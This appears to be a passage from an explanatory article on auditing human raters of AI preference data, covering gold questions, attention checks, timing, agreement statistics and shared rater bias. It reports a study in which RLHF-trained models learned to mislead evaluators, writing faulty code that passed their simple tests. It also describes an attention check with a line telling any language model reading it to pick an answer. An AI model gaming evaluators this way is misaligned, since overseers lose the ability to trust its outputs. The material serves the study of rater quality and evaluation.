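With 20 questions, a stricter cut-off catches more of the weaker raters but also fails more of the good ones. With 100 questions, the developer can almost entirely avoid both passing weaker raters and failing good ones, but only by moving the cut-off as well. If it stayed at one wrong answer in five, the weaker rater would still pass 46 per cent of the time, because she gets one in five wrong on average. Whether a middling rater passes is still a matter of luck. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time passes the 11-wrong cut-off on 58 per cent of attempts.

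Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, complain that projects usually choose the size of such tests without justification. They borrow a method called acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment. They apply it to batches of labels that experts inspect, but the same reasoning works for raters. The developer names an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, and also the risks to tolerate of failing a good rater (α) and passing a bad one (β). The test then needs a number of questions, n, and a permitted number of mistakes, c, such that

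P(at most c wrong, for a good rater) ≥ 1 − α

P(at most c wrong, for a bad rater) ≤ β

The search starts with c, the number of mistakes allowed, at 0. It finds the largest number of questions, n, that still protects good raters and the smallest n that catches enough bad ones. If the smallest n is no greater than the largest, the smallest n is the answer. Otherwise, c goes up by one and the search repeats. For error rates of 5 and 20 per cent, with both risks set at 5 per cent, the search ends at 50 questions with five mistakes allowed. That is more than the 32 questions the square-root rule gives for 1,000 comparisons.

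Klie and colleagues also describe a two-stage version that needs fewer questions. With raters, this would mean giving everyone a short first set, passing those with few mistakes, failing those with many, and retesting only those in between.

Failing a test of gold questions is weaker evidence that a rater is bad when bad raters are rare. Suppose nine raters in ten answer 95 per cent of gold questions correctly and the tenth answers 80 per cent correctly. If the developer gives each rater 20 questions and fails anyone who gets four or more wrong, about one in five of those who fail will be good raters.

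Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, tested two accuracy cut-offs on more than a thousand crowd workers, who judged whether phrases correctly described parts of images. Each batch of 58 judgements included three gold questions, and they scored each worker on the last 30 gold questions answered. The strict cut-off allowed one mistake in 30 and the lenient one allowed eight. A worker who got 95 per cent of gold questions right would fall below the strict cut-off about 45 per cent of the time, although Hata and colleagues softened the effect by accepting any batch in which all three gold answers were correct.

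In this experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two cut-offs. But when workers could see their score and the strict cut-off, 200 out of 267 stopped working after they fell below it.

### What a failed question leaves open

Raters A, B and C each get 20 per cent of their 1,000 comparisons wrong. If the developer draws a gold question at random from the same kind of material, each has a 20 per cent chance of failing it. A would fail because she guessed, B because he took length as a sign of quality, and C because she lied. Since all three are equally likely to fail, one failure is no reason to suspect any of them more than the others, and even a careful rater can fail a gold question by mistake.

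Across a whole set of gold questions, A's score varies by luck, and she passes a set of 20 about 41 per cent of the time. B misses exactly the questions where the shorter response is better, so he always fails a set with four of them and always passes one with three. C's result depends in the same way on the number of medical questions. If the set has no medical questions and the longer response is always better, B and C both get perfect scores.

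Breaking the score down by question type recovers some of this information. Suppose 100 gold questions match the proportions of the full 1,000 comparisons, so that 20 are medical. A and B would each miss about four of these, while C would miss all 20, far more than a rater who guessed. B would stand out on the 20 questions where the shorter response is better. The breakdown doesn't show why the errors occur, though, since a sincere rater who misread the medical guideline would miss the same 20 questions as C.

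### What gold questions miss

Easy gold questions are a poor test of honest error on hard comparisons. Hettiachchi and colleagues had workers draw boxes around the faces in photographs, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose from one to 14. Yet developers favour gold questions with obvious answers, because their answer keys are least likely to be wrong. Hata and colleagues created 11,290 such questions and marked the right answers by hand. One paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress.

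Suppose an honest rater is right on 98 per cent of easy comparisons and 60 per cent of hard ones, and she rates equal numbers of each. Overall she is right 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than A, B or C. She passes a test of 20 easy gold questions with the four-wrong cut-off 99.9 per cent of the time.

Mistakes in the key hurt careful raters most. If two of the 20 answers in the key are wrong, a rater who is right 95 per cent of the time usually loses marks on both, and her chance of failing rises from 1.6 to 21 per cent. Raters who make the same mistakes as the key benefit. If the people who wrote the key also favoured longer responses, B would get full marks for the same errors, and a developer who paid bonuses on gold scores would be paying him to repeat them. A developer can recheck any question that many otherwise accurate raters miss, but this doesn't help if most of the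 raters share the bias in the key.

Gold questions can't detect dishonesty on topics they don't cover. Choosing only questions with certain answers can leave out topics on which informed people disagree. Small topics can also be missed by chance. If a topic makes up 1 per cent of the comparisons, a random set of 100 gold questions has a 37 per cent chance of including none on it. Even if the set includes one, a rater who lies only about that topic gets just that question wrong and passes easily.

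## Attention checks and time on task

Gold questions take a lot of work to make because somebody has to establish the right answers. A developer who mainly suspects low effort can use two easier tools, neither of which requires anyone to know which response is better. An *attention check* is an item that tests only whether the rater read it, such as an instruction to pick the first option. *Time on task* is how long the rater spent on a comparison, which rating software can record automatically.

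### Kinds of attention check

An *instructed-answer* check tells the rater what to select. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) asked people to rate how assertive some explanations were. One explanation contained an instruction to ignore the question and select 6, and the next sentence told any language model reading the text to choose 1. Placing the instruction inside an explanation matters because a rater who skips long responses can still read and follow an instruction that stands alone as a short item.

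The same study used a content check, a multiple-choice question about an explanation that readers could no longer see. The question tests understanding and memory as well as reading, so a careful but forgetful person can fail it.

A *logic item* is a statement that anyone who reads it will answer the same way. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) asked people whether they would rather eat fruit than paper. A *self-report* asks raters how hard they worked. It measures only what they are willing to admit, and a careless rater who wants to be paid has good reason to claim to have worked hard.

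None of these checks requires the rater to compare two responses. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes an annotator who passed the instructed-answer checks but barely agreed with the other annotators about whether TikTok comments portrayed immigrants negatively. Their average agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers excluded this annotator, who may have read every comment and had an unusual idea of what counts as negative.

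### How often the checks misjudge people

Much of the evidence on the error rates of attention checks is indirect, because measuring them directly requires knowing who was paying attention, which is what the checks are supposed to find out. Published data seldom help, since most researchers, according to *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026), remove inattentive people before releasing their datasets. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that most papers also leave out details such as their criteria for rejecting work.

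Saravanos and colleagues tested 564 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All had Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate of at least 98 per cent, and the pay came to more than $22 an hour. Even so, 126 of them (22.3 per cent) failed at least one of three checks. Of these, 94 failed the self-report, 31 failed the logic items and 27 fell short of the minimum time, with some failing more than one check.

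To pass the self-report, a worker had to choose "strongly agree" on a seven-point scale for two statements about their own attention. A careful worker who modestly chose "agree" would fail, while one who clicked "strongly agree" for every item without reading would pass. The worker who didn't read would also get both logic items right, because those statements were obviously true.

Saravanos and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may have been too sensitive. If they had counted only people who failed more than one check, the share of workers who looked careless would have dropped from more than one in five to 4.6 per cent.

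Instructed-answer checks are less subjective, but different respondents also pass different checks. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyses a survey by Berinsky and colleagues that contained four such checks. One asked for the respondent's favourite colour but told everyone to select both red and green. The pass rates were 69, 73, 81 and 81 per cent, and the correlations between the checks were only 0.41 to 0.47.

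The two checks with 81 per cent pass rates had a correlation of 0.44, which means that about 45 per cent of the people who failed one of them passed the other. Some of these people were presumably careless and passed one check by luck, some were careful but slipped once, and others may have drifted in and out of attention during the survey. You can't tell from a single failure which of these happened.

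Requiring a perfect score shifts the mistakes towards excluding people who paid attention. In another experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalyse, people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82 per cent got each question right, but only 66 per cent got all three right. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66 per cent had taken in the tips, so the strict rule excluded some people who had done the reading.

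Their estimate requires at least three checks. If attention is the only thing the checks have in common, the pattern of passes and failures shows how error-prone each check is, and so how many people were attentive. The assumption fails if something else links the checks, such as poor eyesight or weak English. Even when it holds, the result is the proportion of a group that was attentive, and doesn't show whether any particular rater was.

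### How rater A would fare

For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues used 9.4 per cent of training-phase tasks as attention tests and removed anyone who failed two or more. A developer could apply the same two-failure rule to ten instructed-answer checks, each hidden in one of the responses.

Rater A skips 40 per cent of her comparisons, so on average she misses the instruction in 40 per cent of the attention checks. If each check has only two options, she picks the instructed one by chance in half of those cases and fails only 20 per cent of the checks. To keep her job she must fail no more than one of ten checks, and she has a 38 per cent chance of doing so. A careful rater who slips on 3 per cent of checks would have a 3.5 per cent chance of losing her job under the same rule.

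Random clicks pass fewer attention checks when the scale is longer. With six grades, as in NVIDIA's dataset, a random click matches the instruction one time in six. A then fails a third of the checks, and her chance of passing the screening falls to about 10 per cent.

When a test has very few checks, a single mistake can exclude a careful annotator. The qualification test in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* required 80 per cent accuracy and excluded one annotator who got two out of three checks right. With three checks, that threshold allows no mistakes, so a careful person who slips on one check in twenty would fail 14 per cent of the time.

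### Setting a minimum time

An attention check tests a rater only at the moment it appears, while response times can be recorded for every comparison. The idea of using response times to detect low effort comes largely from educational testing, where students often have little reason to try if the result doesn't count.

Wise and Kong proposed a simple measure in 2005. The tester sets a time threshold for each question and treats any answer at or below it as a *rapid guess*, meaning one given too quickly for the student to have considered the question. Each student then gets a score:

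Response time effort = answers above the threshold / all answers

If rater A clicked instantly on the 400 comparisons she didn't read, her response time effort would be 0.6.

The hard part is choosing the threshold. When many people answer the same question, the distribution of their response times may have two peaks, one for guesses and one for real attempts. One method fits a curve to each peak and puts the threshold between them. Another sets the threshold at the time below which answers are no more accurate than chance. That method needs known answers, so a developer could apply it only to gold questions.

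*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated answers to test five methods of identifying rapid guesses. Fitting two curves was the most reliable method when the data contained guesses. The accuracy method also did well when it found a threshold, but it often set one when the data contained no guesses.

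No time threshold completely separates guesses from real attempts, because some guesses are slow and some real attempts are fast. In an earlier experiment with two-choice questions, Holopainen and colleagues found that the methods misclassified between 8.0 and 16.4 per cent of answers. The methods more often misclassify guesses as real attempts than the reverse.

In the simulation's settings, a real attempt typically takes 1.8 seconds, a guess made after a glance at the question takes 0.67 seconds, and a completely thoughtless guess takes 0.09 seconds. Times vary widely around each of these values, which gives the following results for two possible thresholds.

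| Threshold | Thoughtless guesses caught | Guesses after a glance caught | Real attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 87% | 42% | 0.5% |
| 1 second | 95% | 61% | 12% |

The longer threshold catches more guesses, but if one answer in ten is a guess made after a glance, it flags more real attempts than guesses.

### A worked example for comparisons

Usually, too few raters see the same comparison for their times to form two humps. A developer can instead use the length of the text to estimate how long the task should take, as Saravanos and colleagues did for their survey. They assumed a reading speed of 200 words a minute, added 7.5 seconds for each question, and failed anyone who took less than 70 per cent of the total.

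Suppose a comparison has a prompt of 60 words and two responses of 300 and 240 words:

1. The rater has 600 words to read, which takes 180 seconds at 200 words a minute.
2. Choosing an answer adds 7.5 seconds, for an expected time of 187.5 seconds.
3. Seventy per cent of that is about 131 seconds, which becomes the minimum.

The 70 per cent allows for people who read at up to about 290 words a minute. Both this percentage and the assumed reading speed are judgement calls. If the developer had assumed 250 words a minute, the minimum would be 106 seconds.

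A developer should apply the minimum to each comparison, not to the average over a session. Suppose every comparison is as long as this one and rater A reads slowly, at 150 words a minute. She spends about 248 seconds on each of the 600 comparisons she reads and 5 seconds on each of the 400 she doesn't. Her average is about 150 seconds, so she would pass a check on the average despite the 400 comparisons she didn't read.

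If the developer checks her ratings one at a time, all 400 guesses fall below the minimum, and the developer can discard them and keep the other 600, all of which are right. A gold score describes the rater as a whole, so it can't identify which of her ordinary ratings were guesses.

### Fast experts and idle tabs

The same minimum would also flag a specialist who reads everything at 400 words a minute and finishes in about 98 seconds. A doctor might be faster still if one response recommends a lethal dose in its opening line. Her expertise lets her stop reading that response there, because she knows nothing later in it could make it the better one.

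In *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024) argue against using completion time to validate a test for careless workers, because people can work quickly and still do well. They use completion time only as supporting evidence.

A long time is even weaker evidence, because the rater may have left the page open without reading it. Saravanos and colleagues cite a study in which 27 per cent of Mechanical Turk participants reported being with other people during the task, 18 per cent watching television and 6 per cent chatting online. If rater A learns about the 131-second minimum, she can do something else for 140 seconds before each guess. This raises her response time effort from 0.6 to 1 without improving her ratings.

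Completion times and attention checks also flag different people. In one experiment in *Hey, guess what* (2026), about 340 participants each answered around 24 ordinary questions and six attention checks. Nine people failed the checks, but the recruitment website Prolific had flagged only one of them for finishing too fast, and the other eight took a normal amount of time.

### Clicks, scrolling and screenshots

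A record of what happened on the page can correct some of these mistakes. If the second response runs below the bottom of the screen and the rater never scrolled down, she can't have read all of it, however long the page was open. If another window covered the page for three of the four minutes, the developer can subtract those three from the time on task.

Scrolling records are better evidence that a rater didn't read a response than that they did. A rater can scroll to the end in a second without reading, and short responses may need no scrolling. Raters who know that the software logs their scrolling can also scroll just to look as if they are reading.

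The order of a rater's answers is also useful. Ba and colleagues examine how often each answer follows each other answer to find workers who always choose the same option, repeat a sequence or guess at random. If the developer has shuffled which response appears on the left, a careful rater's choice shouldn't depend on the previous one, so a rater who alternates between left and right will stand out. Rater A is harder to find this way because random guesses follow no sequence.

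Some employers monitor the rater's whole screen. HuffPost Greece relays a New Scientist report in which a worker called "Bob" describes a tool that took screenshots at random moments. Bob's job was to find colleagues who were secretly using AI, and he sometimes saw ChatGPT open in another tab or a desktop folder whose name suggested AI use. Screenshots can therefore provide direct evidence of how someone worked, but they would not show a chatbot used on a separate phone.

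### Why raters B and C pass everything

Rater B reads both responses in every comparison before choosing the longer one. He finds every hidden instruction, takes the full reading time and scrolls to the end, so he could truthfully tell the developer that he paid attention.

Rater C does all of this too, because she has to read the responses to know which medical answer to reverse. She also has a good reason to pass attention checks, since she may lose the chance to misreport if she fails them.

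These tools therefore make A look worse than B and C, although all three are right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a developer employs equal numbers of each and removes every comparison that A skipped. This removes a third of the errors, but they are the random ones that pooling would have reduced anyway, and all the remaining errors are systematic.

If a rater scores badly on gold questions but passes well-hidden attention checks and takes a plausible amount of time, low effort becomes a less likely explanation. Honest error and deliberate misreporting both remain possible.

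### Raters who hand the work to an AI model

Some raters give the task to a chatbot and submit its answer. Cox reported for 404 Media in September 2026 that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs over this. One contractor said almost nothing else gets people removed quickly. Another, who had been using AI, shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

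Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI systems. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes people as soon as it confirms a violation.

It is hard to confirm. An internal document that Cox obtained bars reviewers from using AI detectors such as GPTZero, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and tells them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The contractors said that reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI writing and very fast work. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, since some people like dashes and others work quickly, so a reviewer needs to find several together.

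The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the raters, because doing so would make the signs easier to hide. But this prevents an honest rater from responding to the evidence against her.

Many of these signs appear only in writing. NVIDIA's raters had to justify every choice, so reviewers had some text to examine. Zhang and colleagues removed people who pasted in their written feedback or seemed to have used AI to produce it. When a rater only clicks on the better response, a reviewer can check only the timing and whatever the screen shows.

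Workers can easily remove even the written signs of AI use. One worker, whom HuffPost Greece calls "Alice", said she told the chatbot to avoid the usual habits of AI writing, and that only the most careless people get caught. She described the practice as widespread, but she and the other workers are anonymous, and their accounts don't establish how common it is. AI agents can also pass ordinary attention checks by themselves, so a pass doesn't prove that a person did the work.

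A rater who submits a chatbot's choice as her own is making little effort and lying about her work, even if the choice is correct. The same is true of a rater who clicks at random and claims to have read everything.

A correct label may still do harm. Suppose rater A gives her 400 unread comparisons to a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time. She gets 360 of them right instead of 200, and her overall accuracy rises from 80 to 96 per cent. She would then score higher on gold questions than an honest rater who is right 95 per cent of the time.

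But the developer paid for evidence of what a person thinks, and 40 per cent of her ratings record a chatbot's choices. If the chatbot is biased towards longer responses, its errors resemble B's. When three raters consult the same chatbot about the same comparison, the developer may count one judgement as three votes.

A worker can use a chatbot and still put in effort. "Carol", a worker, said she began by asking an AI model to check her finished work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. She was still making the judgements herself then, even if she was breaking the rules. Later she found it easier to run everything through the model.

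## Agreement between raters

Another way to check ratings without an answer key is to give the same comparison to several raters and see how often they choose the same response. Agreement depends on the raters' judgement, whereas attention checks and timing records only help show whether they did the reading. But because this method compares raters only with one another, it can miss errors they share. Disagreement can also have causes other than carelessness.

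### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It makes raters look better than they are, because two people who each pick a response by tossing a coin will match half the time. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons:

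| | Second rater chose left | Second rater chose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater chose left | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| First rater chose right | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

1. They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 comparisons, so observed agreement is 0.75.
2. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would choose left on 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the comparisons and both would choose right on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51.
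3. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters per item. *Krippendorff's alpha* (α) works with any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing, and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The two raters in the table disagree on 25 per cent of comparisons. Their 200 ratings contain 115 lefts and 85 rights, so two ratings drawn at random would differ 49.1 per cent of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.491, which is also 0.49. On a graded scale, both alpha and weighted kappa can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

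The correction for chance can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when AI systems should use what they remember of a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 paired items in a set and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 per cent of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5 per cent, so kappa was 0. The data had too few rejections to test whether the annotators would agree on one, so the low kappa doesn't mean they judged badly. Ordinary comparisons rarely have this problem if the developer shuffles which response appears on the left, because the answers then split about evenly.

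### How much raters agree in recent datasets

Reported agreement varies widely. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed only 56 per cent of the time, although all the participants had passed two attention checks.

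Agreement was higher in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters compared replies for dementia care. It was higher still in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where three annotators followed a protocol with four stated criteria. All three annotators gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, despite having four labels to choose from.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings for two well-known datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters clearly differed about which response was better on 39 per cent of comparisons in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

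| What the raters judged | Raters per item | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | varied | α = 0.12 |
| MultiPref | 4 | weighted κ = 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, with disputed items included | 3 to 5 | weighted κ = 0.39 |
| Research reports | 3 | Fleiss' κ = 0.43 |
| Replies for dementia care | 3 | Fleiss' κ = 0.52 |
| Comparisons with four stated criteria | 3 | Fleiss' κ = 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, as released | 3 kept | weighted κ = 0.89 |

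These figures aren't strictly comparable, because a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and the tasks offered different numbers of options. Wang and colleagues also report the 0.89 only for the 40,476 comparisons they released, after filtering out the widest disagreements, which probably explains part of the gap between the two HelpSteer datasets. A developer who discards disagreements before measuring agreement will get a high figure no matter how the raters worked.

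Accuracy can also be higher than the rate at which raters agree. Two raters like A, each right 80 per cent of the time, agree only 68 per cent of the time, but a majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The experts' 71.4 per cent agreement is therefore not a ceiling for models trained on their labels, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats it as a practical upper bound. Similarly, the AI judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority verdict 72 per cent of the time, far more often than two people matched each other.

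### Four reasons for low agreement

The experts' 71.4 per cent agreement could result from guessing or from pairs that are hard to judge. If the experts would all have agreed after careful reading, each would have to guess on about 35 per cent of the pairs to lower agreement that far. Agreement would also be 71.4 per cent if they read everything but split evenly on the 57 per cent of pairs that were toss-ups. A developer should replace the raters in the first case but not in the second.

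Careless raters lower agreement at random. If only a few people in a large workforce are careless, they are fairly easy to notice because they disagree with everyone else about equally on every kind of item. If most people are careless, nobody stands out because almost everyone has low agreement.

Hard items lower agreement even among careful raters. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, a number theory problem. A response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who knows the mathematics will reject it, while others may find it plausible. Any panel with mixed knowledge would probably split on this item because of its difficulty.

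Raters given unclear instructions end up answering different questions. When Yeh and colleagues re-annotated Anthropic's HH dataset, they chose not to give their three annotators a strict definition of "better". In the groups of comparisons with low agreement, they attributed 37 per cent of the disputed cases to different thresholds for what counts as helpful or harmless, and 29 per cent to different criteria. Another 28 per cent involved questions with no objective answer, such as where to travel, and only 2 per cent were mislabelled. But the annotators had to explain every choice in writing, which makes careless clicking unlikely, so the 2 per cent cannot be used to estimate carelessness in a paid workforce.

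Careful raters with clear instructions still have real differences of view. In one example from the MultiPref data, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of such disagreements and linked 38 per cent of those in MultiPref and 44 per cent of those in HelpSteer2 to how much detail the raters wanted. Format, vague prompts and refusals to answer were also common causes, and one disagreement could have several.

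The study concludes that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from rater error. The evidence against rater error is weaker, because the researchers worked out the causes by reading the prompts and responses, and none of their ten categories covers a rater who didn't read them. If a careful rater chose a short answer and another rater clicked on the long one without looking, this method would count the dispute as a difference of taste about length.

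*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement *noise* when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and *signal* when it comes from the raters' beliefs and experiences. This distinction helps in deciding how to handle a dispute, but only after someone has found out what caused it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, adds that the causes interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters only when their backgrounds lead them to read it differently.

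### The same comparisons in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to find which source of disagreement dominates by having the same people rate the same material in two formats. They took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset and recruited 33 computer science graduate students, who had an hour of training. In one format, the students scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked the better one or neither, and marked how large the difference was. Two students rated each item. The students completed the two formats at different times, with the items reshuffled.

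Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. This doesn't support the common belief that people compare more consistently than they score. But the students disagreed about mostly different items in each. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two of its ratings were at least three points apart. About 10 per cent of items were ambiguous with single scores and 13 per cent with comparisons. The overlap between these two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where unrelated sets of that size would overlap by roughly 0.1.

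They conclude that very few items are ambiguous whatever the task, and that disagreement depends more on how the developer sets the task than on the individual item. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for this dataset. The second is less well supported, because careless lapses would produce the same result. A student's attention lapses on different items from one week to the next, and the study has no measure of attention that would separate these lapses from an effect of the format. Individual students also picked the same response in both formats only 60 per cent of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing responses (59 per cent). Repeating one format unchanged would have shown how much of this mismatch came from students' own inconsistency rather than the change of format.

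Removing the ambiguous items, about a tenth of the data, raised kappa to 0.70 for single scores and 0.72 for comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign of high quality, but that reasoning is partly circular, because removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

### Careful raters who are wrong together

High agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose raters A, B and C each judge the usual 1,000 comparisons, and the developer shuffles the responses so that chance agreement is 50 per cent.

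| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters like A (guess on 40%) | 68% | 0.36 |
| Two raters like B (favour length) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Two raters like C (reverse medical answers) | 100% | 1.00 |
| A with B, A with C, or B with C | 68% | 0.36 |
| Any of the three with a perfect rater | 80% | 0.60 |

Two raters who have the same bias or tell the same lie have a kappa of 1, but if either is paired with a rater who makes no mistakes, the pair's kappa is only 0.60.

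In two older experiments, careful people made the same mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to look for factual errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions had made some of the writing cautious and some assertive. The researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

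| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers reported factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. They were not obviously careless, and by the usual standards they were good workers. In an earlier round with a similar set-up, they marked down more than 97 per cent of the responses that belonged to a different prompt. Agreement in that round, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

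The researchers based their own rates on only about 60 outputs for each instruction, and they knew what they were looking for. Whether the workers' errors were honest is also debatable. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a worker who trusted a confident tone and didn't look anything up had skipped part of the task. The attention check could not detect this, because workers could notice a response to the wrong prompt just by reading it.

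In the second experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages or write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge whether the outputs were correct, and paid them for being right. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made the evaluators worse at judging whether the outputs were correct.

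| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In a pilot study, programmers had tended to check code with a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests too. People who check in the same way miss the same faults, and the evaluators' judgements of programs correlated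 more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49).

The programming result is the better evidence of honest error, although it comes from only ten people and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). The passages in the question task were about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) long. Reading one at 200 words a minute would take more than 18 minutes, so nobody could do the reading that the judgement required within the three-minute limit.

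The models in both experiments are now old, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. The pattern has since appeared in newer data. In Jha's 2026 study of MultiPref, pairs of crowd workers who agreed with each other sometimes chose the opposite response from pairs of experts who also agreed. Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar when they used AI models as raters. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with kappas above 0.8, but the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

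### Coordination and shared strain

Raters can also agree because they copy each other. Suppose five people rate the same clear-cut comparisons. Two work carefully and always agree. The other three share a chat group, where one posts random answers and the other two copy them. Each of these three matches the other two every time and the careful raters half the time, which averages 75 per cent. Each careful rater matches the other careful rater every time and the group of three half the time, which averages 62.5 per cent. The group looks more reliable than the careful raters, and it wins every vote because it is the majority. The same problem arises when three raters who have never met consult the same chatbot, and a developer who pays raters for agreeing gives them a reason to do either.

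Very high agreement can be a warning sign. Careful raters who work independently disagree on close calls, so if three raters give the same answer on every close call while the other raters disagree, the three may be sharing answers. Or they may just have the same honest habit, as raters like B do.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters prefer. They suggest, for example, that raters under strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort over replies that move on to practical help. Since many raters work for the same vendor under the same conditions, their preferences could move in the same direction without the raters coordinating or sharing a fixed bias.

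The arithmetic is simple. If a fraction f of the ratings come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the whole dataset shifts by f × δ. With f at 20 per cent and δ at 15 points, a reply that should win 50 per cent of the time wins 53 per cent. More ratings collected under the same conditions leave that shift in place. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For raters in groups of n whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within the group,

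effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much independent information as 48.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the effect. Their evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses. They offer an audit framework, predictions and a plan for a pilot study. In the pilot, they would look for the comforting style in the outputs of three versions of a public model. This could show that their measures work, but not that stressed raters caused the style.

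If strain changes what raters prefer, agreement checks would be a poor way to detect it, because they compare each rater with colleagues under the same strain. A developer would do better to check whether ratings change over a long session or after a run of distressing prompts. A rater affected in this way would still be honest, since she would be reporting what she prefers at the time.

### What happens to an honest minority

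Developers sometimes remove the raters who agree least with everyone else. This works if most raters are careful and make their errors independently, but it fails if the majority shares a mistake.

Suppose a panel has seven raters like B, who always choose the longer response, and three who are always right. Each B agrees with the other six every time and with the accurate raters 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 93 per cent. Each accurate rater agrees with the other two every time and with the seven B's 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 84 per cent. A developer who drops everyone below 90 per cent removes all three accurate raters. Agreement on the panel rises to 100 per cent, but average accuracy falls from 86 to 80 per cent.

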